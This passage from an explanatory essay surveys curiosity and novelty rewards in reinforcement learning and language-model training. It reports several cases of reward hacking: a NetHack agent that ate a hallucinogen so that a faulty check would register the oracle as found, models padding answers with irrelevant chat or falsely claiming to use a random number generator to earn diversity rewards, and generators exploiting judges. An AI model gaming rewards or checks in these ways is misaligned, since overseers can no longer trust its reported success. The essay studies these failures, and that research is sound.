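The answer is different when the agent doesn't know how long the seed is. If every length is equally likely, a try at a 17-bit seed is half as likely to succeed as a try at a 16-bit seed, and a try at an 18-bit seed is a quarter as likely. The agent should start with the shortest seeds and stop at the length where the chance of success no longer justifies the time each try takes. A faster agent spends less time on each try, so it should continue to longer seeds.

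Theorists have proposed rules for the related decision of when to stop gathering observations. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that normally pursues the task reward. If the best exploration plan is expected to yield more information than a threshold, the agent follows that plan for a while. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually returns to sources that once seemed to offer too little information. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he expected the information-seeker to behave similarly, leaving a source of information, exploring elsewhere and eventually coming back.

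Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, replace the threshold with probabilities. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition of m steps is

min { 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain }

where η is a constant. This is at most 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/1,100 for a ten-step one. Inq does not commit itself to finishing, so it has to make the same random choice at every step along the way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem inefficient. They reply that an agent locked into long expeditions would keep losing large amounts of reward. They prove that Inq's performance at the task approaches the best possible in every world a program could generate, as long as the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted.

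Neither rule helps with the cipher. The theory puts no limit on how much BayesExp and Inq can compute, so they would find the seed after a few pictures. Those pictures also give a real agent enough data to find the seed, but it has to decide how much computation to use on them.

### Evidence from larger agents

The neural-network experiments in earlier sections mostly compared rewards rather than agents of different sizes. Burda and colleagues' surprise-driven agent got further in *Super Mario Bros.* with more parallel training, but the game contained no noisy TV. Jarrett and colleagues warned that large networks in an ensemble can come to agree early, which might make an agent seek noise less, but only by making it explore less overall. Neither finding shows how the time an agent spends at a noisy TV changes with the size of its world model.

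Researchers could test this by training agents with world models of several sizes on the same reward, in a maze that contains both a television and a cipher with a short seed. With a surprise reward, I expect agents with larger models to stop seeking the cipher if their models learned to break it, but to keep seeking the television. With a disagreement reward, they might stop seeking both, but only if their models generalized well from one random picture to the next.

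### What capability repairs and what it makes worse

A more capable agent should avoid failures that come from mistaking structure for noise or being unable to learn the structure, as with the agent that kept firing at the walls.

Greater capability does less to stop an agent from seeking worthless facts. Cohen and colleagues show that exploration dies away if the agent's initial beliefs have finite entropy, because the agent then has only a finite amount of information to gain. This also seems to protect the ideal information-seeker from an endless book. The table above lists the book at 800 bits because it counts the symbol on every page as part of the hypothesis. An agent that also considers hypotheses involving randomness can use a much shorter description, in which each page's symbol is chosen at random and then stays fixed. Once the agent believes this, it learns nothing more about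 how the world works from a new page, and it loses interest.

However, the corridor of puzzle boxes fits the same kind of description, so the agent would lose interest in new boxes too. If its hypotheses instead listed every page and every rule, it would prefer the book again, so it has no reason to prefer the boxes in either case.

Greater capability can make an agent that is rewarded for surprise better at seeking noise. Suppose the agent is beside a television that gives 8 bits of surprise per step, and another television 20 steps away gives 16. With γ = 0.99, staying yields a discounted total of 800 bits. Walking to the other television yields 0.99²⁰ × 1,600, or about 1,309 bits, even if the agent sees nothing surprising on the way. An agent that plans far enough ahead would leave at once, but one that plans only six steps ahead would never discover that leaving is better. The self-modifying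 agent in AIXIjs likewise changed course only when the tempting tile came within its planning range.

A still more capable agent might make its own noise, for example by putting a random source in Ring and Orseau's delusion box. On a screen of 1,000 black-or-white pixels, it could expect at most 1,000 bits of surprise from one picture, and only if every pixel were an independent coin toss. Any pattern the agent had learned to expect would lower the reward. A perfect surprise-seeker would therefore do best with a screen full of static, and an agent may keep exploring only because it can't produce that static.

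## Novelty and diversity rewards in language-model training

A language model can produce its own unpredictable input instead of having to find it, because its actions are words, and a string of randomly chosen words is as hard to predict as the pictures on the television. Researchers have nevertheless begun to reward language models for novelty and diversity, because ordinary training makes their answers too similar.

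### How training narrows a model's answers

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm turns the reward r_i for answer i into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

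The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

Reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever worked first, which earns it another reward. Over a long training run, this leads to entropy collapse, in which the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) says that studies of GRPO-style training consistently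 report entropy collapse.

Training can also narrow the range of meanings in a model's answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on everyday requests, using a second model's quality scores as the reward. On a benchmark of requests with many good answers, the average number of distinct answers fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Answer quality improved, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, rising from 31.9% to 48.7%.

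Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tracked the loss of diversity during training on mathematics. They counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once, and compared this with sampling the untrained model equally often. The model in training had solved more questions at first, but the untrained model eventually overtook it. The model in training had also tried fewer different answers than the untrained model on questions it had not solved. GRPO provides no training signal from a question when every answer is wrong, so the loss of diversity must have spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones.

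### Similar answers from different models

Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and a nearly identical prompt. They found one dominant comparison rather than two. Of 750 responses, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. The many rarer images included a candle, a glacier and a calligrapher, and most of them came from responses that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

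The topic of time also favoured the original claim, since it was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They also object to the original measure of similarity, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to one prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the original threshold for convergence. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. People might also describe time as a river, but nobody has yet compared their answers with the models' answers to the same prompts.

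Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. This helps a user who wants a fresh metaphor, but it helps less in training, where a model has to try an unfamiliar method before it can learn that the method works. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons why this is difficult: only the final answer is graded, and one early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

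### Paying a model to be unsure

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy of the model's choice of next token to the training objective:

H_t = −Σ_v π(v) log π(v)

Here π(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v. The bonus is largest when every token is equally likely, reaching 17 bits per token with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. Text generated this way is gibberish, so the designer has to keep the bonus small. The usual complaint is that the bonus brings no significant gain to language-model training, and *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies with this result.

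Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a model is exploring well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that average entropy did not consistently track reasoning performance in the small model Qwen2.5-3B. A fall in entropy can mean that the model has stopped making certain errors, cut some padding or lost a correct method. The paper reserves "harmful collapse" for a loss of distinct correct solutions that comes with either fewer questions solved over many attempts or worse results on unfamiliar material. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that most methods for controlling entropy are heuristics and that how they work is poorly understood. They report that their own method, which reweights each token by its estimated effect on entropy, beat other methods on six mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

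The entropy bonus also ignores which token the model picks. If the model gives one continuation 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits whichever it writes. CDE, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, instead pays for how improbable the model found the answer it actually wrote:

B = −(1/T) Σ_t log π(o_t | q, earlier tokens)

Here q is the question, o_t is token t of the answer and T is the answer's length. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. Dividing by T means that extra text raises the bonus only if it is more surprising than the rest. The full reward is

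r̃ = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

where α scales the bonus, κ caps it relative to the ordinary reward, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 3 and ω = 1, the bonus can raise the reward for a right answer to at most 1.33 and for a wrong one to at most −0.67. Unexpected successes earn the most and confident mistakes the least, but gibberish with a wrong answer can never outscore a right answer.

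The cap gives less protection when all the answers are wrong. If seven of eight wrong answers score −0.9 and the oddest scores −0.8, GRPO divides these small differences by their standard deviation, and the oddest gets an advantage of 2.65, more than a right answer got in the earlier example. On questions too hard for the model, training could therefore push it only towards odder text.

Dai and colleagues warn that an unconstrained bonus might encourage surprising but bad answers, although they show no example. Their results suggest that the bonus should shrink during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged its scores over four mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO scored 48.2, as did training with a constant bonus weight, during which the model's entropy kept fluctuating. Cutting the weight sharply partway through training gave 50.6. On the 2025 AIME, the gain was 2.5 points, equivalent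 to less than one of the competition's 30 questions.

The clearest benefit of the bonus was in calibration. Early in plain GRPO training, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference later vanished, so its confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was correct. Training with the bonus preserved the difference.

Unusual wording can raise perplexity just as an unusual method can. A correct textbook proof written in verse would therefore earn a large perplexity-based bonus without containing any new mathematics.

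### Paying for unfamiliar answers

CDE's second bonus is for training algorithms that use a critic, which is a network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The critic has several output heads, each trained on a different sample of past answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. This is a form of ensemble disagreement in which the heads predict rewards instead of observations. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 heads but barely changed with two.

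The disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on science questions than on the training questions, as expected of a measure of unfamiliarity. Nonsense could earn this bonus at first, but if the model kept writing the same sort of nonsense, the heads would learn that it always fails and would stop disagreeing. This protection depends on the heads generalizing from one piece of nonsense to the next.

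*Navigate the Unknown* (2025) applies Random Network Distillation to text. The predictor network learns from complete questions and answers instead of game frames, and each answer gets one novelty score. Scoring after every token could encourage the model to write longer answers, because each token would add a reward. A single score removes that incentive, but the model still has an incentive to write random text, which is always new to the network, like static on a screen.

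Counting, by contrast, can make nearly every answer look familiar. Dai and colleagues converted the model's chains of reasoning to lists of numbers, called embeddings, and applied the hashing method of Tang and colleagues to them. Most landed in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. *ExTra* (2026) also uses embeddings but rewards the distance between them. This needs no further training, but it can only detect differences that the embeddings capture.

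### Paying for rare final answers

Song and colleagues apply the count bonus only to final answers, which avoids comparing long texts. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Counting is feasible because even a large sample from the untrained models contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

A model could exploit this bonus by changing only the number at the end of its response. As a precaution, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so the bonus trains only the reasoning before it. The model could still state an arbitrary number at the end of its reasoning.

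The plain bonus helped models solve more training questions, but it did not reliably help on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers does harm. A wrong answer is always marked wrong, so a model has nothing to learn from repeating it. Guessing could also explain the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that tries a new number every time will eventually give the right one without understanding the question. A further test used questions that the untrained model had failed 512 times. Models trained with the improved versions of the bonus again solved more of these in training, but no method meaningfully improved results on the test questions.

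One improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a negative one after that. Another version ignores history and penalizes each answer for matching others in the same group. These are the average test scores at the end of training, in percent:

| Bonus | Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | Llama-3.1-8B, best of 32 | Qwen-2.5-7B, one attempt | Qwen-2.5-7B, best of 32 |
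|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count | 23.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count minus a constant | 22.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats | 23.8 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

"Best of 32" counts a question as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. The gains are small, and some are no larger than the spread between the three runs of each method. Song and colleagues also describe how each idea could fail, though they observed neither failure. A model rewarded for historically rare answers might fill a group with one rare answer, and a model penalized for repeats might keep giving the same eight wrong answers indefinitely.

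### Multiplying quality by difference

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, pays for answers that are both good and different. A classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The diversity of an answer is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, and the reward is

r = quality × diversity

with diversity scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers compared this with several alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

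| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality, with more weight on unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| Quality × share of new four-token sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

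DARLING also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the third row is the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, rewarding diversity adds 2.6 points of quality rather than 6.5, but it more than doubles the number of distinct answers. Favouring unlikely text, which is close to a perplexity bonus, recovered less than half of the lost diversity and lowered the win rate.

DARLING's average score for a single attempt on four sets of competition problems was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's with Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.9 points higher with the 14B version. For the best of 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

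The version that counted new four-token sequences produced the best-documented case of degenerate novelty in this line of work. On mathematics problems, the model often switched to another language or added comments on the problem's difficulty. In one example, it gave its final answer and then wrote about which parts had been hard, what it had learned, similar problems it expected to see and how it would rate its own performance. Its single-attempt score was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO.

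The model added idle chat to its solutions even though the reward multiplied novelty by correctness. Correct solutions to the same problem share many phrases, while idle chat can be different every time. Suppose a solution has 300 four-token sequences and 100 of them appear in no other answer, so its diversity is 100/300, or 0.33. Adding chat with 300 sequences that appear in no other answer raises the diversity to 400/600, or 0.67, which doubles the reward without changing the mathematics.

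Judging meaning makes this trick harder, but a model can also add content that nobody wants. When Li and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pick a number from 1 to 100, it chose 53 all four times. After DARLING training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of those answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. The model was only writing text, so the claim was almost certainly false. Asked to name one shop that sells wallets and give no reasoning, the original model said "Amazon" all four times. The trained model named three different shops across four answers and gave several reasons for each. Li and colleagues count the two answers that named the same shop as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ.

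Li and colleagues present these answers as successes. The diversity reward may not have caused their faults, since the model that scored quality may also have given detailed answers higher scores. Still, a reader who wanted only the name of a shop got more text but no more useful information.

Multiplying quality by diversity can also reward a mediocre answer more than a better one. Suppose five of eight answers share an idea and have a quality of 0.9, while a sixth differs from all the others and has a quality of 0.5. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven, so its reward is 0.9 × 3/7 = 0.39, while the sixth answer's reward is 0.5 × 7/7 = 0.5. This can't happen when quality is scored as either 0 or 1, because a wrong answer always gets zero.

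But if every answer is wrong, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Curiosity rewards were meant for that situation. A multiplied reward can preserve several solutions that a model already finds, but it can't guide the model to a first correct one. It may help indirectly if variety learned on easier questions carries over to harder ones, and DARLING's gains were largest on the hardest of the four question sets.

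Rewarding differences in meaning still requires a way to decide which responses count as the same. For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on another language model's labels of whether two solutions used different strategies. It matched those labels in 89% of 200 test cases, and training can reward a model for exploiting the classifier's errors.

### Whether any of this is curiosity

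Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling these methods curiosity. CDE's perplexity bonus measures whether a model has written something varied, and a model can be unsure of its own words for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. It may know exactly where Paris is and still be undecided about how to begin the sentence. They propose that a curious agent should meet four commitments, plus a fifth in open-ended work where nobody has set the question:

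| Commitment | What the agent does | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predicts how the world will respond to its actions | Score predictions that it makes before acting |
| Update from interaction | Improves those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that did not see the observations |
| Act to learn | Chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn | See whether it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops when it loses its intrinsic reward |
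| Retain the improvement | Keeps what it learned after the observations leave its context | Clear the context, with and without clearing its stored state |
| Choose what to investigate | Sets its own questions | None |

By this standard, a curious agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment. Generating many varied hypotheses and testing them in any order would not be enough.

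One objection is that language models already improve their predictions as their context grows. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that this can satisfy the first two commitments, but argue that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to improve and loses the improvement when the context is gone. Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interaction is not enough, citing a study in which agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it.

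Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it could count as lasting improvement. Amayuelas and colleagues' weakest reply is that this change comes between episodes, too late to affect what the agent does next in the current one. Many agents in the tradition they draw on also trained at intervals over many episodes. The designer often chooses where an episode ends, and moving that boundary wouldn't make an agent any more or less curious.

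Their criticism fits the perplexity bonus better than it fits CDE as a whole. The critic's heads predict how a checker outside the model will mark an answer, and they improve as they receive those marks. If the checker counts as the environment, disagreement between the heads nearly meets the first commitment. The commitment also suits mathematics less well than the study of materials. Someone trying to break the cipher can make progress by thinking about pictures they have already seen, without any new response from the world.

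The commitments also do not require the agent to learn anything worthwhile. An agent could meet the first four by choosing to read the book of random symbols, remembering each page and correctly predicting it on a second reading. It could meet the fifth by deciding for itself to read the book.

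## Letting models trained on human text judge what is interesting

Most people shown the five devices would pick up the puzzle box and ignore the television without calculating anything. Since 2023, several groups have tried to get this kind of judgement from large language models. These models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including what people say about things that fascinate or bore them, so they might be able to guide an agent towards what is worth exploring, even if nobody can express the reasons as a formula.

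Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that optimizing hand-made definitions of what is interesting often leads to pathological behaviour. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for learning progress could keep putting silverware into slightly new arrangements forever, because each arrangement is something it can learn.

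### Filtering out dull tasks

OMNI chooses which task an agent practises next:

1. The method estimates learning progress on each task from the gap between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. Tasks with more progress get a larger share of the training.
2. A language model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. Its prompt includes a few worked examples.
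3. The method multiplies the share of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

If 90 boring tasks and 15 interesting ones all show the same progress, the boring tasks take up 86% of training without the filter and 0.6% with it.

Zhang and colleagues used these numbers of tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They counted 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks. The table shows how many tasks each agent learned to do at least 20% of the time:

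| How the method chose tasks | Crafter, interesting or boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model's filter | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The filter did almost as well as an ideal one that followed the researchers' labels, but this mainly shows that GPT-3, the language model used in Crafter, could tell "collect wood" from "collect seven wood" after seeing examples of such choices. The total in the Crafter column is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the labels. The filtered agent also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, although it hardly practised them.

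In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code that checked for success. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when tasks were chosen by learning progress and 0 when they were chosen at random. Those two methods chose from randomly generated tasks of up to ten stages, most of which were too hard. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

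*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets language models write the whole environment. One model proposes a task after reading similar tasks from an archive of successes and failures. Another writes the program for the simulated world and its reward. A check then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent trains on the task, and the result goes into the archive. In one run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross.

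OMNI-EPIC produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the judgements of interest. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts only solved tasks that are suitably difficult and that a language model considers interesting. This measure favours a system that has already filtered its tasks by a similar judgement. It was also uncertain which tasks had been solved, since 50 human participants agreed only 72.7% of the time with the program's verdicts on whether the robot had completed its task.

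### Rewarding suggested goals

A language model can also supply the reward directly. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called ELLM, which works like this at every step:

1. A captioning program describes what the agent can see.
2. A language model reads the description and the list of possible actions, and suggests goals such as chopping down a tree.
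3. The agent acts, and the captioning program describes what happened.
4. Another language model turns the description and the goals into embeddings, and the method measures how similar they are.

The reward is

r = the highest similarity between the description and any suggested goal

if that similarity exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode.

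Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter after adding many pointless actions, such as eating a zombie. The ELLM agent reached about 6 of the game's achievements per episode. An agent given the correct goals reached 9, while agents trained with RND, APT or a reward for any new action reached fewer than 3. Novelty alone was a poor guide because most of the new things an agent could try were useless.

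The language model's suggestions were far from perfect:

| Type of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Contrary to common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Unsuited to the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

Almost a third of the rewards were for goals that contradicted common sense, although these made up 16.4% of all goals. Part of the increase arises because an agent can't collect rewards for impossible goals. But if the agent had achieved sensible and nonsensical goals equally often, the nonsensical ones would have made up only about 20% of the rewards. Some of them may have been easier to achieve.

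The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a Crafter player needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. They suggest adding a novelty reward such as RND. This would lead the agent to explore some things the language model didn't suggest, but it would also bring back some of the problems the language model was meant to solve.

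### Turning preferences into a reward

Suggesting good goals is harder than recognizing a good result. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) therefore asked a language model only to compare pairs of events. They used NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a dungeon with a new layout each time. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens."

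The researchers collected messages from earlier agents' games and formed half a million pairs. For each pair, Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, chose the message that suggested better play, or neither. A small network then learned a score r for each message, so that the probability of preferring message a to message b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

A message that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of the time. The agent's intrinsic reward for a message m is

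r_int = r(m) / N(m)³

if r(m) is above the median, and 0 otherwise. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, so a second appearance earns an eighth of the original reward and a tenth appearance earns a thousandth.

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the Motif agent stayed alive longer and killed more monsters. The score-trained agent also killed its pet in 99.4% of games because doing so earned points, compared with about 33% for the Motif agent.

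The reward still needed protection against repetition, because the agent got caught in endless loops when the researchers removed the division by N(m)³. Llama 2 had favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a human player, but the agent had no way to use them in this version of the game. An agent can therefore get stuck on something that people find interesting, because the judgement doesn't account for what the agent can do with it.

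### The agent that hallucinated its target

The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in one branch of the dungeon. The only task reward was 50 points for finding the oracle. Agents trained on that reward alone made no progress, and neither did agents that also received a novelty reward. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

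However, when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It did this instead:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. The game then displays monsters as other creatures.
3. It found another monster and stayed beside it without fighting back, even if the monster attacked.
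4. If the character survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the game eventually displayed the monster as the oracle. The task's program checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it declared success.

The agent had in effect turned on a "noisy TV", a source of random observations, and waited for one that counted as success. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent would fake success in much the same way.

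Neither reward produced this behaviour by itself. With the task reward alone, the agent learned nothing because it never collected the reward. With Motif's reward alone, it learned useful skills, such as surviving and killing monsters, but had no reason to stand peacefully beside something that looked like the oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that rewards that lead to good behaviour separately can lead to bad behaviour when combined. They suggest it might also happen in other systems, such as chat agents.

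Motif's reward suggests how the agent might have found the trick. The highest-scoring messages included several about killing monsters and two that offered the player a corpse to eat. An agent that often killed and ate monsters would eventually eat a yellow mold, and some of the resulting hallucinations would produce the oracle. The 50 points would then reinforce the whole sequence.

The faulty check in the task reward had been harmless only because no agent was skilled enough to exploit it. A more capable agent trained on the task reward alone might have found the same loophole. Combining the rewards made the agent capable enough to find it, so testing each reward separately would not have revealed the problem.

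A small change to Llama 2's instructions removed the behaviour. The new prompt asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, mentioned improvement towards the goal, and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". With the resulting reward, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle. This effect was hard to predict from the wording, and the same change made no noticeable difference to agents trained for the game score. A more dependable remedy was to reject any success the agent achieved while hallucinating. Motif could still solve this version of the task, though less often.

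### Later systems

More recent methods have extended the idea to images and robots. *SENSEI* (2025) uses a model that reads both images and text to judge which of two images is more interesting, and turns these judgements into a reward. The agent's world model learns to predict that reward, so the agent can head for places it expects to be interesting and then explore uncertain situations from there. However, Amayuelas and colleagues point out that SENSEI's criterion for what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins, so the agent's discoveries can't change it.

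*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses a language model to restrict exploration. Given a written requirement, the model writes a short program that lowers the reward for skills that violate it. With this program, a simulated cheetah learned not to flip over, while an agent trained without it flipped often. This works well when designers know what to avoid, but the original exploration reward still determines what counts as interesting.

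AutoDiscovery, described by Amayuelas and colleagues, applies a related method to scientific data. It measures a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change to choose which hypotheses to explore next. The model supplies the beliefs needed to calculate information gain, rather than judging directly what is interesting. The quality of the reward depends on those beliefs, because a well-known fact missing from them would be rewarded as much as a real discovery.

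### What the judgement leaves out

These methods are attractive mainly because they should rule out television static as interesting. People describe static as dull, and language models are trained on those descriptions. A model therefore does not need to observe static 25,600 times, or estimate how much of its uncertainty is noise, to judge it uninteresting.

The protection is weaker if the television shows random photographs. A captioning program might describe a volcano, then a wedding, then a giant squid, and a judge that read only the captions could find them all interesting. Counting repeated captions would not help while new ones kept arriving. To reject the television, the judge would need to know that the pictures were random and unrelated to anything the agent could investigate.

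Models that judge descriptions also make simpler mistakes. In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, Llama 2 preferred a message about "a staircase up" to one about solid stone, wrongly explaining that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. The researchers also noticed that it generally preferred longer messages. When Du and colleagues replaced ELLM's perfect captions with ones from a trained network, the network often reported achievements that had not happened, although the agent still explored fairly well.

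*A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are broadly matched human ratings, but usually failed to reproduce how much people differ from one another. This matters for exploration because a judge that follows the average rating can miss problems that only a few people find very interesting. For example, if one person in ten rates a problem 10 out of 10 and everyone else rates it 2, its average is 2.8, so the judge would always choose a problem that everyone rates 5 instead. Many agents using similar judges could then ignore the same unusual problems.

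The form of the question also affects how useful the answers are. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and people mostly agreed when asked whether an image was interesting, but both said yes to almost every image. An agent would learn little from such answers. Motif and SENSEI avoid this by asking the model to compare two observations, though the model must still pick one when both are dull unless it can decline to choose.

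A judge trained on human writing is also likely to undervalue things people have not written about, which may include some of the most important discoveries. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of discoveries will help the judge generalize beyond human data, but leave this for future work. Human curiosity is also not always a good guide to what is worth learning.

### A harder test

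Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interest to show flaws once something optimizes against it, and they suggest correcting the model repeatedly with new human ratings. Their own experiments were a weak test of this, because the language model that proposed tasks was not trained to obtain high ratings. Motif was a stronger test because it trained agents on a fixed reward, but those agents could only trigger messages that NetHack's programmers had written, and could not write new ones to earn more reward.

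A judge's rare errors may not show up until a system chooses from many proposals. Suppose the judge gives an absurdly high rating to one in every 10,000 worthless proposals. A system that picks the highest-rated of 10 worthless proposals has a 0.1% chance of picking an overrated one. If it picks from 100,000, the chance is over 99.99%.

Researchers could test whether a model's judgement of what is interesting stays reliable when another model is optimised against it. They would train a language model to propose tasks, using the judging model's rating as its only reward. At regular intervals, a panel of people would rate the proposed tasks, and researchers would train new agents on them, then give the agents unfamiliar problems to see whether they had learned anything useful. Neither the panel's ratings nor the test results would influence the training. A comparison group of agents would practise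 tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

The judge's ratings should rise, since the training rewards higher ratings. If the panel's ratings and the agents' results also keep improving, the judge remains reliable even when the task generator is trained to raise its ratings. If they stall or fall while the judge's ratings continue to rise, the task generator has probably learned to exploit the judge. Repeating the experiment with a judge that receives fresh human ratings would show whether they can correct the judge's errors as fast as the generator learns to exploit them, and how many ratings this requires.

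## What human curiosity follows

Asking a language model what is interesting relies indirectly on human judgement, so it helps only if people's own curiosity leads them to worthwhile things. Psychologists have tested whether it does, using the same measures that engineers use as rewards. The evidence is mixed on whether people avoid getting stuck on a noisy TV, as researchers have long believed they do.

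### Why the middle is interesting

Older theories treat curiosity as a kind of discomfort. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne (*Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*, 1960) held that uncertainty is unpleasant and that people look for knowledge to relieve it. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) explains that on this view more ambiguity produces more curiosity. Theories of arousal, meaning how much something excites or alerts a person, add an upper limit. In these theories, a moderately complex sight holds attention because it excites the viewer the right amount.

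George Loewenstein's information-gap theory of 1994 also predicts a peak in the middle, for a different reason. It holds that curiosity depends on the gap between what a person knows and what they want to know, and that learning a little about a subject initially widens that gap. Someone who hasn't opened a detective novel has no questions about its murder. After one chapter they want to know who did it, and after the last chapter they are no longer curious because they know the answer.

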